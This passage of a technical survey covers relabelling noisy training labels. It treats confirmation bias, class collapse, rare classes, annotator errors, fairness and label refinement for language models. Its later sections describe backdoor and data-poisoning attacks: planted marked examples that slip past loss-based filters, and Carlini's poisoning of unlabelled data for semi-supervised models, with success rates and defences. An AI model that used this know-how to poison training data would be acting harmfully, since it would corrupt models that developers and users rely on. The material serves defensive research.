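Most of the components made little difference at 20% noise, but at 90% noise three of the reduced versions lost between 24 and 57 points after their best epoch. Chen and colleagues found that, in the version that never mixes labels, the mixture model failed to converge in some rounds and rated more than 95% of the labels as probably clean, when 81% were wrong. The networks then trained on those labels, which spoiled the estimates in later rounds. Further tuning of settings such as the learning rate could stabilise the training.

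Robust LR still proposes many wrong labels when there are many classes. Fan and Li measured how often its proposals were right for wrong labels that it had rated as doubtful. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 96% were right, but on CIFAR-100 only 77% were right at 20% noise and 42% at 80% noise. A label is most likely to be flipped when it looks doubtful and the proposal looks confident. In such cases on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, 12.3% of the proposals were wrong.

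### Errors that persist

Confirmation bias can keep an error in place without creating new ones. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026), a method for outlining organs in medical scans, is an example. It starts with one labelled heart scan and 74 unlabelled ones. The first rough outlines come from features that a large general-purpose model extracts from the scans. In each round, a smaller network trains on the outlines from fresh weights and then redraws them.

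The researchers scored the outlines on the unlabelled scans with the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when an outline matches the expert's exactly and 0% when the two do not overlap. The score rose from 47.3% to 73.5% after one round and 76.7% after two, then stayed between 76.4% and 76.7% up to round eight. In the three test scans shown in the paper, the network made the same errors in the same places from round three on.

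The researchers conclude that the labels carry the bias from round to round, even though the relabelling loop retrains the model from scratch each time. Retraining from scratch is therefore not enough to remove a mistake that is already in the labels.

The early gains depended on information from outside the loop. Between rounds, the method redrew the 10% of outlines that the network was least certain about, using the outlines of scans to which the general-purpose model gave similar features. The test score rose from 72.0% in round one to 76.8% in round two with this step, but stayed at 45% to 46% without it.

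Errors that merely persist do not lower label accuracy any further, but they set a ceiling on it.

### Errors that spread

Wrong corrections spread when they change which label is most common among similar examples. Suppose 55 of 100 similar truck photographs are labelled "truck" and 45 are labelled "automobile". In round one, the loop wrongly flips 12 of the 55 to "automobile". Now 57 are labelled "automobile", and the next model gives that label a probability of about 0.57 for the whole group. With a threshold of 0.5, the loop flips the remaining 43 as well. If round one had wrongly flipped only four labels, "truck" would still have led 51 to 49, and the next model could have corrected all the errors in the group.

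*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of object detection (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), describes a related process in which wrong labels distort the features a network learns, and the distorted features lead to more wrong labels in later rounds.

*PIEClass* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured a decline in text classification. Starting with only the class names, a pretrained language model labelled the documents, and a classifier trained on the most confident 10% of those labels. In each later round, the classifier relabelled the documents and passed on a growing share of its most confident predictions.

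With this plain form of self-training, label accuracy on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses fell quickly from round to round, partly because each round was designed to admit less certain predictions. A test on AG News avoided this problem by keeping the share of documents selected at 20% in every round. The classifier's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.847 in the first round, then 0.815, 0.775, 0.780 and 0.780. Zhang and colleagues explain that almost the same documents were selected each time, so the classifier increasingly overfitted to them.

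Plain self-training was more accurate on three of seven datasets than a classifier trained once on the first labels, and less accurate on the other four. The full method, which passes a label on only if several differently trained classifiers agree on it, was more accurate on all seven datasets than the classifier trained once.

How long a model trains between rounds also matters. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator that takes labels for stressed words or emotion as input. People had labelled 0.5% to 20% of the recordings. The generator labelled the rest by searching for the label that let it reproduce each recording best. It then trained on all the recordings for 3, 10 or 50 epochs before relabelling them, and kept its weights from one round to the next.

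With 1% of the stress labels and 50 epochs per round, the F1 score of the generator's labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. With 50 epochs, the emotion labels also ended up less accurate than the first model's, whatever the size of the labelled set. Training for 10 epochs gave the most reliable results, though 3 epochs sometimes did better in late rounds. This fits the finding that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise wrong labels, since a short round ends before the network memorises much, but Sanders and colleagues did not measure memorisation directly.

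Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in image classification. DivideMix normally flags suspect labels once per epoch, and they made it do so for every batch, so that a wrong decision had less time to influence training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 58.1% with 80% symmetric noise but did not change with 20%. The gain at 80% is not very convincing, because Chen and colleagues list 59.6% for ordinary DivideMix at the same stated noise rate.

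Label accuracy can fall over several rounds for reasons other than feedback. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained on its own labels for Bash, a command language. Their accuracy fell from 90.6% in round one to 80.6% in round three, but the tasks also became larger each round, and larger tasks are harder to label correctly.

### Predictions that collapse onto a few classes

In a collapse, the model assigns more and more examples to one or a few classes. It can start with a small imbalance. Suppose dogs and foxes are equally common, and a photograph looks equally like either. A model trained on equal numbers of both labels gives "fox" a probability of 0.50. If relabelling raises the share of "fox" labels to 60%, the same photograph gets 0.60, and at 75% it gets 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 then no longer stops borderline photographs from being relabelled "fox", and each one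 that is relabelled raises the share again.

Arazo and colleagues expected this problem early in training, when most predictions are wrong and a network tends to choose the same class for everything. They therefore added two terms to the training loss. One penalises the network if its average prediction strays from equal shares for all classes, and the other pushes each single prediction towards one class. On CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, they varied the weights of the two terms:

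| Validation error | Weak push towards one class (0.4) | Strong push (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak balance term (0.1) | 29.6% | 84.0% |
| Strong balance term (2) | 14.8% | 23.4% |

A network that gave every image the same class would have an error of 90%, so the 84.0% suggests an almost complete collapse. The error rate alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't show which classes the network chose. A balance term of this kind suits datasets with equal class sizes, like the ones in these experiments. On data with rare classes, it would push the model to assign too many examples to those classes.

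Sanders and colleagues call the decline in their 50-epoch runs "model collapse", but their evidence is a fall in F1 scores, which does not show whether the labels concentrated in a few classes.

Unequal class sizes make a collapse more likely. When a model marks the pixels of a single image as object or background, the more common of the two can dominate the updates, according to *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026). Unequal confidence across classes has a similar effect. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) trained a classifier on 3,467 labelled tweets and used it to label more. After one round, its mean confidence was 0.94 for one class and 0.87 for another. A single threshold of 0.9 would favour the first class, and its share of the training data would grow with each round. Because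 of this risk, the study limited how many new labels each class could receive.

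## Data on which confidence misleads: shared errors, rare groups and poisoning

A model's confidence is weak evidence for a proposed label when its mistakes follow a pattern. This happens when annotators make the same mistake on similar examples, when a class or group is too small for the model to learn, when an example has several right labels or none, and when someone plants bad examples in the data.

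### Mistakes that annotators share

People who label the same photograph independently often make the same mistake. In the CIFAR-10 crowd labels of Wei and colleagues, a single worker's labels were wrong 18% of the time and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the majority vote would have been wrong about 6% of the time.

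Unanimous mistakes show the same thing. At least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of the images, so all three were right on 59.79%. They agreed on 60.27%, which means they agreed on a wrong label for 0.48%, or about 240 images. Independent and evenly spread errors would have produced three or four. The official label may be the wrong one for some of the 240, but checking whether annotators agree would not flag any of them.

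The errors are more concentrated in CIFAR-100N, where a single worker labelled each image. For most classes, the wrong labels came mainly from fewer than four other classes. About 20% of snake and worm photographs got the other animal's label. Workers also chose some labels too often and others too rarely. They chose "man" more than 750 times, although the dataset has 500 photographs of men, so at least a third of those labels were wrong. They chose "streetcar" only about 200 times, although there are 500 photographs of streetcars.

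For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A model that averages over such a class learns the wrong label, as with the earlier group of trucks mostly labelled "automobile", unless features within the class separate the correctly labelled images from the rest. Wei and colleagues found differences within classes when they divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of images with similar features and counted the labels in each. With artificial class-dependent noise, the groups had nearly the same mix of labels, but with human labels the mixes differed clearly.

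Labelling guidelines can also cause shared errors. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that object-detection datasets differ in how tightly annotators draw boxes and how finely they divide the classes. Self-training inherits these conventions and can amplify them.

Shared errors are hard to detect from the model's output, because the prediction and the label agree. A skewed count of labels per class, like the surplus of "man", sometimes reveals them, but only if the practitioner knows roughly how large each class should be.

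### How much cleaning methods lose on human errors

Wei and colleagues trained the same methods on human labels and on artificial noise with the same class-to-class error rates. The table gives the accuracy on artificial noise minus the accuracy on human labels, in percentage points, so a positive number means that human errors did more damage:

| Method | CIFAR-10, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10, worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
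|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.4 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Co-teaching+ (two networks pick low-loss examples for each other) | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| DivideMix | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ELR (holds predictions close to those of early training) | −0.8 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The cleaning methods lost much less accuracy than ordinary training. But the comparison measures only the damage that depends on individual images, because both kinds of noise confuse the same pairs of classes equally often. The total damage is larger. On CIFAR-100, replacing the official labels with the human ones cut DivideMix's accuracy from 76.9% to 71.1% and ordinary training's from 76.7% to 55.5%.

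The labels in the "worst labels" column are also noisier than those from normal annotation, because Wei and colleagues used a wrong label for an image whenever any of its three workers had given one. This concentrates the errors on confusing images.

Test accuracy understates the problem for someone who wants clean labels. Fan and Li found that only 58% of the proposed corrections to doubted labels on CIFAR-100N were right.

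Networks also memorised images more easily with human labels than with artificial noise in experiments by Wei and colleagues, who counted an image as memorised when the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. The reason is probably that workers tend to mislabel images that really do look like another class. A checkpoint early enough for random noise may therefore be too late for human errors.

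Cleaning methods look less effective on medical data. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on datasets that included three with real labelling errors. In one of the three, community health workers had graded photographs of the retina, and a panel of experts supplied the reference grades. In another, software had extracted the labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' reports. On average across the three, the two most accurate methods change how the network trains without selecting or relabelling any examples. All three datasets also have classes of very unequal size, which is a separate reason for selection to fail.

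### Rare classes

A rare class can disappear in a round that improves the labels overall. Take 1,000 photographs, 950 of dogs and 50 of foxes, and suppose that 10% of the labels in each class are swapped, so that 45 foxes and 95 dogs are labelled "fox". A model that has not yet learned to tell the animals apart gives every photograph a probability of 0.86 for "dog" and 0.14 for "fox". All 140 "fox" labels then have a high loss of 1.97, whether they are right or wrong, and with a confidence threshold of 0.8 the loop changes them all to "dog".

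| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled "dog" | 855 | 950 |
| Dogs labelled "fox" | 95 | 0 |
| Foxes labelled "fox" | 45 | 0 |
| Foxes labelled "dog" | 5 | 50 |
| Label accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The round fixes 95 labels and breaks 45, a net gain of 50 correct labels, but it leaves no fox labels for the next model to learn from.

Ma and colleagues observed nearly the same thing on DermaMNIST, a set of skin photographs with seven classes, one much larger than the rest. They gave about 20% of the 7,008 training images a wrong label that was plausible according to a model trained on clean data. They then ran Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other to train on. It kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. For two small classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was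 zero. The correct labels in these classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset.

Overall accuracy, averaged over the last five epochs, gives little hint of this:

| DermaMNIST | 20% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.0% | 55.4% |
| Co-teaching | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| DISC | 79.5% | 68.2% |
| DivideMix | 66.7% | 66.9% |

At 50% noise, all three noise-handling methods had much higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, but that figure mostly reflected accuracy on the largest class. Co-teaching and DISC were less accurate than ordinary training on most of the other classes.

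DISC relabels some of the images it rejects, so it is the closest of the three to a relabelling loop. In the largest class, which needed relabelling least, its corrections let the model train on nearly every image with the right label. In one small class, it discarded all the correctly labelled images, and in the others it used fewer and fewer of them as training went on.

To check that rarity was the cause, Ma and colleagues removed images from a nearly balanced set of tissue images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. On the original set with 20% noise, the methods they tested beat ordinary training in every class. On the reduced set, Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (87.6% and 88.2% against 82.5%) but did worse on the small classes. CDR, which limits memorisation without selecting examples, beat ordinary training in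 every class. These tests use artificial errors, but the controlled comparison is good evidence that selecting by loss harms rare classes.

*Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) also reports that correct labels in rare classes can have higher losses than wrong labels in common ones. Its method ranks losses within each class instead of across the dataset. This removes the bias against rare classes as a whole, but it does not make their labels reliable. In the example with foxes, 95 of the 140 "fox" labels are wrong, so a rule that kept the best 90% of each class would keep mostly errors.

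*Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) describes how the gap between common and rare classes grows. A model trained on few examples of a rare class hardly improves on that class, so it selects examples of it badly, and the next phase of training has even fewer good ones. As training went on, selection improved in common classes and got worse in rare ones.

### Confidence can differ between classes of equal size

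A classifier can have low confidence in a class that isn't rare. The tweet classifier described earlier had a mean confidence of 0.94 for tweets about policy problems and 0.87 for a catch-all class of tweets about neither problems nor solutions. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* treats the problem class as a majority class, but one expert's labels for the training set put 39% of the tweets in that class and 40% in the catch-all.

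The gap still distorted the new labels. In an early round, 58% of the labels that the classifier added were "problem", 32% were "solution" and only 10% were "other", even though "solution" was the smallest class in the hand-labelled tweets, at 21%. This is probably because "other" tweets, such as birthday greetings, travel notes and event announcements, have little in common, so the model has no single pattern on which to base a confident prediction. In a later round the share of "other" rose to 17%.

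The classifier did best when it had added only 192 labels to the 3,467 it started with, at a threshold of 0.94, and slightly worse in later rounds. Practitioners should therefore compare confidence class by class, even when the classes are the same size.

### Minority groups within a class

A group can also be small within every class, as when patients of one ethnicity are a minority of both the sick and the healthy. Repeated relabelling can harm such a group without changing the size of any class, so counting the labels in each class would not reveal the harm.

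*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested how label errors affect calibration in different groups, using a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which inverted images made up a 30% minority group. It trained models with three methods designed for noisy labels, including DivideMix. Calibration for the majority group held up until more than about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority group was sensitive even to low error rates. The same confidence threshold can therefore correspond to different accuracy in each group, even if the model is well calibrated on average.

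Errors can also depend on group membership, as when past decision-makers judged one group's members more harshly. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, simulated such errors on nine standard datasets. In one version, each member of a chosen group got the positive label with a probability equal to the noise rate, whatever the true label. They applied six correction methods, trained a simple classifier on each corrected dataset and measured the difference in false-positive rates between the groups.

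The method that recovered the most original labels barely changed the classifier, which was about as unfair as one trained on the noisy labels. This may be because the method relabels examples that its own models misclassify. If those models have learned to associate the group with the positive label, their predictions match the biased labels, so the method leaves those labels unchanged. A method that relabels whole clusters of similar examples kept the difference between groups smallest but made the classifier much less accurate. A third method, which relabels an example only when two very different models agree, gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy.

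The same experiment shows that cleaning the test labels can hide a method's failures. When the researchers corrected the test labels with the method they had used on the training labels, the classifier appeared more accurate than on the original test labels for three of the six methods.

The evidence on groups is weaker than that on rare classes. Inverted images only crudely represent a real minority, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues chose the protected group and the positive class arbitrarily, so the simulated discrimination may not resemble real discrimination.

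### Examples with more than one right label

Some labels that look wrong are also correct. Wei and colleagues found many CIFAR-100 photographs that show objects from two classes, most often a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to write "man", which is treated as an error in the experiment. Wei and colleagues did not count these images, but they expect the problem to grow with the number of classes.

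Suppose that 100 such photographs have 55 labels of "flatfish" and 45 of "man". The model's probabilities would settle near 0.55 and 0.45, and a loop with a threshold of 0.5 would change all 45 "man" labels to "flatfish". The labels would become more consistent, but each change would replace one right answer with another. A high threshold would leave these labels unchanged, and a mixed label can keep both answers.

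The clearest sign of this kind of example is that careful annotators disagree about it. In the social-media study, two political scientists labelled the tweets and gave the same label to 89.6% of them. When a model disagrees with one expert on a disputed tweet, that expert's label may not be wrong. Relabelling until the labels match either expert much more than 90% of the time would mostly reproduce that expert's habits.

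Disputed examples did little harm there. They made up about 10% of the training set, or 359 tweets. The researchers trained two language models with and without these tweets, using the first expert's labels. Leaving them out changed the smaller model's F1 score by less than 0.01 on either expert's test labels. It raised the larger model's score from 0.810 to 0.836 on the second expert's labels but hardly changed it on the first expert's.

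### Examples outside every class

Relabelling cannot correct an example that belongs to none of the classes. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so the model still proposes one of them. If the classes are dog, fox and cat, the model might label a photograph of a wolf "dog" with a probability of 0.90. Recalibrating the model on images of dogs, foxes and cats does not help, because it adjusts the confidence only for images like those.

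Such examples are easiest to find when they look like nothing else in the dataset. The model may then spread its probabilities evenly over the classes, which is the sign Sun and colleagues use to separate them from mislabelled examples. The wolf is harder to find because it looks like one class in particular, so the loop would treat its new label as a confident correction.

The loss can help identify outsiders that are very different from the rest of the data. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, trained an image generator without labels on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. Early in training, the model did better on the digits, so dropping the examples with the highest loss removed mostly clothing. Digits and clothing are much easier to separate than wolves and dogs. In both cases the practitioner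 should drop the outsiders or lower their weight in training, as Albert and colleagues did.

### Planted examples that look clean

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can plant a backdoor. The added examples carry a mark, such as a small pattern, and the model learns to predict the attacker's chosen class whenever the mark appears. The model behaves normally on inputs without the mark, so its test accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

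Planted examples can pass a loss-based filter because they are easy to learn. Photographs of trucks differ in angle, colour and background, but the planted mark is always the same and always appears with the same class label. The network learns this pattern quickly, so the loss on the planted examples falls and the filter treats their labels as clean. Held-out predictions do not help, because the model making them was trained on other planted examples that teach the same association.

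Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, compared the training loss on planted and clean images for nine attacks, each on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the planted images. For six of the attacks, the loss on planted images was almost zero after two epochs. The more reliably an attack worked, the faster this loss fell. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a later comparison of attacks and defences, found the same in most cases, but not for some attacks of a simple early type called BadNets.

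A relabelling loop could also add the attacker's wrong labels to clean data. Once the model has learned to associate the mark with the attacker's class, it may confidently assign that class to an untampered photograph that contains something similar to the mark. The loop then replaces the photograph's correct label, and the next model trains on one more example of the false association.

### Poisoning a model that labels its own data

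An attacker can poison training data without controlling any labels if the model supplies them. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied methods that train on a few labelled images and a large unlabelled collection, which may come from the internet. The attacker only adds images to the unlabelled collection, aiming to make the trained model assign a chosen wrong class to one chosen image.

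These methods spread labels outwards from the labelled images. Once the model is confident about an image, it trains on its own label for that image and becomes more confident about similar ones. Someone who chooses the unlabelled images can therefore influence where the labels spread. The model then reinforces any resulting errors by training on them, just as a relabelling loop reinforces its wrong corrections.

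Carlini tested the attack against three leading methods on three image datasets, with eight attempts in most settings. The attack succeeded 67% of the time when the planted images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and 91% of the time when they made up 0.5%. The models' accuracy on normal test images did not fall. Earlier attacks on ordinary supervised training that also left every label correct needed to alter about 1% of the labelled data.

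More accurate methods were more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely against four older ones with an accuracy of about 60%. When Carlini made the new methods less accurate by training them for less time and with a smaller network, the attack succeeded less often. His explanation is that better methods extract more from the unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker has put there.

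More labelled data gave uneven protection. With 0.1% of the unlabelled images planted, the number of successful attacks out of eight was:

| Method | 40 labelled images | 250 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

These success rates do not apply directly to a relabelling loop, because the given labels offer some protection until the loop overwrites or drops them.

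Two papers from 2022 extended the threat from single images to backdoors. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* showed that poisoning 0.2% of the training data could plant a backdoor in semi-supervised models, even when the attacker didn't know the network or how the rest of the data were distributed. The attack also got past leading backdoor defences. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* found simple attacks that worked consistently without control over the labels, and attributed their success to their effect on the model's own proposed labels.

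### Defences against poisoning

Shen and Sanghavi proposed loss trimming, which drops examples instead of relabelling them. It trains a model, keeps a fixed share of the examples, choosing those with the lowest loss, then retrains on them and repeats. For linear models with corrupted outputs, they proved that the model's distance from the true parameters at least halves in each round, down to a floor set by ordinary noise. The proof requires enough clean data and a kept share smaller than the clean share, which a practitioner has to estimate.

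Their analysis also shows that consistent errors can mislead the method. Suppose 55% of the data follow the right pattern and 45% follow a single wrong pattern. If trimming keeps 40% of the data, the kept examples could all follow either pattern, and the loop can settle on whichever one is closer to the starting model. If it keeps 50%, the kept examples can't all follow the wrong pattern.

Trimming can help only if the bad examples have higher loss than the clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi found that this held early in training for a backdoor with 250 planted images, and they report that trimming was effective against it. Li, Koren and colleagues found that the planted examples had the lower loss in their nine attacks. They attribute the earlier finding, that networks fit clean examples first, to the simple attacks used to test it, and the BadNets exceptions in BackdoorBench support this explanation.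 Against stronger attacks, trimming would keep the planted examples and drop difficult clean ones.

Removing the examples with the lowest loss is not reliable either, because some planted examples keep a high loss, several attacks work with as few as 50 or 100 planted images, and after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore first widens the gap in loss between clean and planted examples. Early in training, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, the method pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near that level, while planted ones fall below it anyway. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and, for the rest of training, updates the model to raise their loss, which breaks the association between the mark and the class.

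Across ten attacks, the resulting models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data, and the attacks succeeded about as often as expected by chance. Isolating 1% was enough even when half the images were planted. In a dataset with no planted examples, though, the isolated 1% would be the clean examples the model learns most easily.

Carlini's defence detects planted images by tracking how predictions change during training. The prediction for an ordinary unlabelled image is influenced by many other images, while the predictions for planted images mainly influence one another. After each epoch, the method records the change in every prediction and checks whether it follows the changes in the predictions for a few other images one epoch earlier. This separated all the planted images from the clean ones in every setting he tested. When an attack had failed, though, the method still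 found all the planted images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another. The defence requires training the model again after the planted images are removed, which doubles the amount of training. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. He recommends filtering the data automatically and having people review only the few flagged images, because reviewing everything would cancel the savings that make unlabelled data attractive.

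## Relabelling the written answers used to train language models

A label can also be a piece of text. Developers train language models on questions paired with written answers, some of which are wrong, and a relabelling loop can replace the wrong answers with ones the model writes. This is harder than relabelling photographs because the model has no fixed list of classes to choose from.

### Confidence without a list of classes

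A classifier divides its probability among a few classes, whereas a language model divides it among all possible texts. It builds an answer from tokens (words or parts of words), and the answer's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 0.6%, even if it is a good answer. Many other wordings may be just as correct.

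For questions with one checkable result, a practitioner can have the model answer several times and take the most common result as the proposed label. *Unsupervised Prompt Learning with Few-shot Examples for Answering Objective Questions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of answers that give this result as the confidence. If seven of ten solutions to a maths problem end in 42 and three in 48, the proposed label is 42 with a confidence of 0.7.

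In each round, the method revises the instructions given to the model, collects new answers and adds them to the earlier votes, without retraining the model. If four of the next ten solutions end in 42 and six in 48, the total is 11 to 9 in favour of 42, so the label stays the same but its confidence falls to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.6, the method would stop showing this problem to the model as a worked example.

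Answers that agree with each other can still be wrong. A model that treats "30% off" as "subtract 30" may give the same wrong price ten times out of ten. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, expect most errors in written answers to be systematic in this way, because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases. Open-ended requests, such as "explain how a random forest works", have no final result to compare, so a person or a model has to judge the text itself.

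### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions with written answers and learns to give those answers a high probability. In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers and the model trains on their preferences. A common method for the second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair it raises the probability of the preferred answer A and lowers that of the rejected answer B, compared with the model at the start of the stage:

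```
margin = β * [ ln(p_new(A) / p_start(A)) - ln(p_new(B) / p_start(B)) ]
loss   = ln(1 + e^(-margin))
```

The setting β controls how much training changes the model. At the start the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22, so further change can reduce it only a little. With β = 0.1 it falls only to 0.63, and the model keeps changing.

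Ye and colleagues found that DPO works badly when both the written answers and the comparisons are unreliable. A small β let the model move too far toward wrong preferences, while a large β kept it too close to the fine-tuned model to unlearn the mistakes in the written answers. When they replaced the comparisons with an oracle that always chose the better answer, DPO improved the model, and a small β worked best.

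### Iterative label refinement

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to change the training answers instead of the model. To test it, they needed tasks with known solutions and a supervisor that makes mistakes. They trained a small language model on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it answer the other half. Its answers became the given labels for a larger model. They also trained a version of the small model as a judge, to tell correct answers from worse ones written by half-trained copies of the small model.

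Each round then works as follows:

1. Split the questions and their current answers into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the larger model on each half.
3. Have each copy write a new answer to every question in the half it did not train on.
4. Where the new answer differs enough from the current one, have the judge compare the two. For mathematics, "enough" means a different final number.
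5. Replace the current answer if the judge prefers the new one, but replace at most 15% of all answers. If the judge accepts more, keep the replacements about which it is most confident.
6. Fine-tune a new model on the whole updated dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

The answers from step 3 are held-out predictions. They can improve on the given answers because the larger model was more accurate on new questions than the small model that taught it.

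Ye and colleagues reason that the data improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but that is enough only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the current ones. Suppose that for 300 questions exactly one of the two answers is right, the current one in 180 cases and the new one in 120. A judge that is right 55% of the time corrects 66 wrong answers but replaces 81 right ones with wrong ones. The judge has to be right more than 60% of the time for a net gain. The cap helps here if the judge's most confident choices are its most accurate.

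### Results on grade-school mathematics

The table shows the share of test problems solved after each round on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO comparing new answers with the given ones | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
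| cDPO (assumes that some preferences are wrong) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO (corrects for a known share of wrong preferences) | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

Label refinement gained two points between the first and third rounds, while DPO lost accuracy in every round. Label refinement's small drop in round four may be noise, since Ye and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 points for a comparable DPO result. From the second round on, cDPO did slightly better than plain DPO, while rDPO did slightly worse in every round. Neither matched label refinement, possibly because both assume random errors and the small model's errors were systematic.

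Refinement also beat DPO at writing database queries and following instructions safely. Its advantage on mathematics was larger when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.

Ye and colleagues credit part of the success to retraining from the pretrained model, which keeps a new model from inheriting its predecessor's errors. But, as in the heart-scan experiment, retraining does not remove wrong answers already in the data. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the model that wrote the given answers were built from the same small model, so the judge may miss some of the mistakes in those answers.

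### Removing the judge and changing the cap

When Ye and colleagues replaced 15% of the answers per round without any comparison, the model became less accurate on every task. This is surprising because models fine-tuned on the given answers had been more accurate than those answers on new questions. Ye and colleagues suggest model collapse as a possible cause. Using even a weak judge gave better results than using none.

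The cap mattered less. On GSM8K, a 5% cap improved the answers too slowly and high caps made the results less stable from round to round, but all caps above a certain level led to about the same label accuracy. A practitioner can therefore start near 15% without much tuning, though the evidence comes from one dataset.

### People as writers and judges

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with online workers writing and comparing the answers. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. Capping changes at 10% of the answers worked best in the first round, so at most 100 answers changed per round.

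One worker described a random forest as a natural forest missing from maps. The model proposed an explanation of the machine-learning method of that name, and another worker chose that answer. In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions. Training on the refined data improved the model faster and more consistently than DPO, which either improved it slowly or levelled off after a quick start.

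Workers accepted fewer model answers in the second round. The model's answers may have become too complex to judge in under a minute, or they may no longer have been better than the current ones. A falling acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether judges have reached the limit of their ability or the data need no more changes.

### Building labels from solved sub-problems

Another way to get better answers is to split a hard problem into parts that the model can already solve. *Compositional Self-Improvement* compared this with having the model answer the whole problem directly. The problems grew larger in every round, as they did for the paper's Bash labels, so part of any decline in accuracy is due to their size.

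In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, such as the four 2s in 3111022227. The model first learned the task on strings of up to ten symbols, and the strings grew to 83 symbols over eight rounds. To label a long string, the composed version split it in two, asked the model for the longest run in each part and kept the longer one. This can give the wrong label when a run crosses the split, so a filter removed strings that had the same symbol on both sides of the split.

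| Share of new labels that were right, first to last round | Answered directly | Composed, no filter | Composed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 87.1% to 54.9% | 94.5% to 89.5% | above 96% throughout |
| Addition of long numbers | 0% throughout | 38.0% to 3.2% | above 96% throughout |
| Routes through joined rooms | 0% throughout | 99.1% to 93.8% | not needed |

In the addition task, a bad rule can combine correct partial sums into a wrong total. To compute 1160 + 2245, the rule adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then writes them side by side as 33105 instead of 3405. The filter removed sums in which a digit carries over from one block to the next.

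The share of composed labels that are wrong is at most the share with a wrong part plus the share for which the rule fails even when every part is right. If each of four parts is wrong 2% of the time and the rule always works, at most 8% of the labels are wrong. Composed labels are sure to be more accurate than direct ones when this upper limit is below the model's error rate on whole problems.

Over many rounds, accuracy on larger problems depends heavily on how accurately the model solves their parts at the start. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms solved 80.9% of larger layouts after twelve rounds, while one that initially solved 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

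Highly accurate labels can also leave out some cases. The filtered labels in the first task never contained a run longer than those in the original short strings. The final model was right on 97.6% of ordinary longer strings, but its accuracy approached zero when a run crossing the middle was three symbols longer than any run in either half. More rounds would not have helped, because no training label contained such a run.

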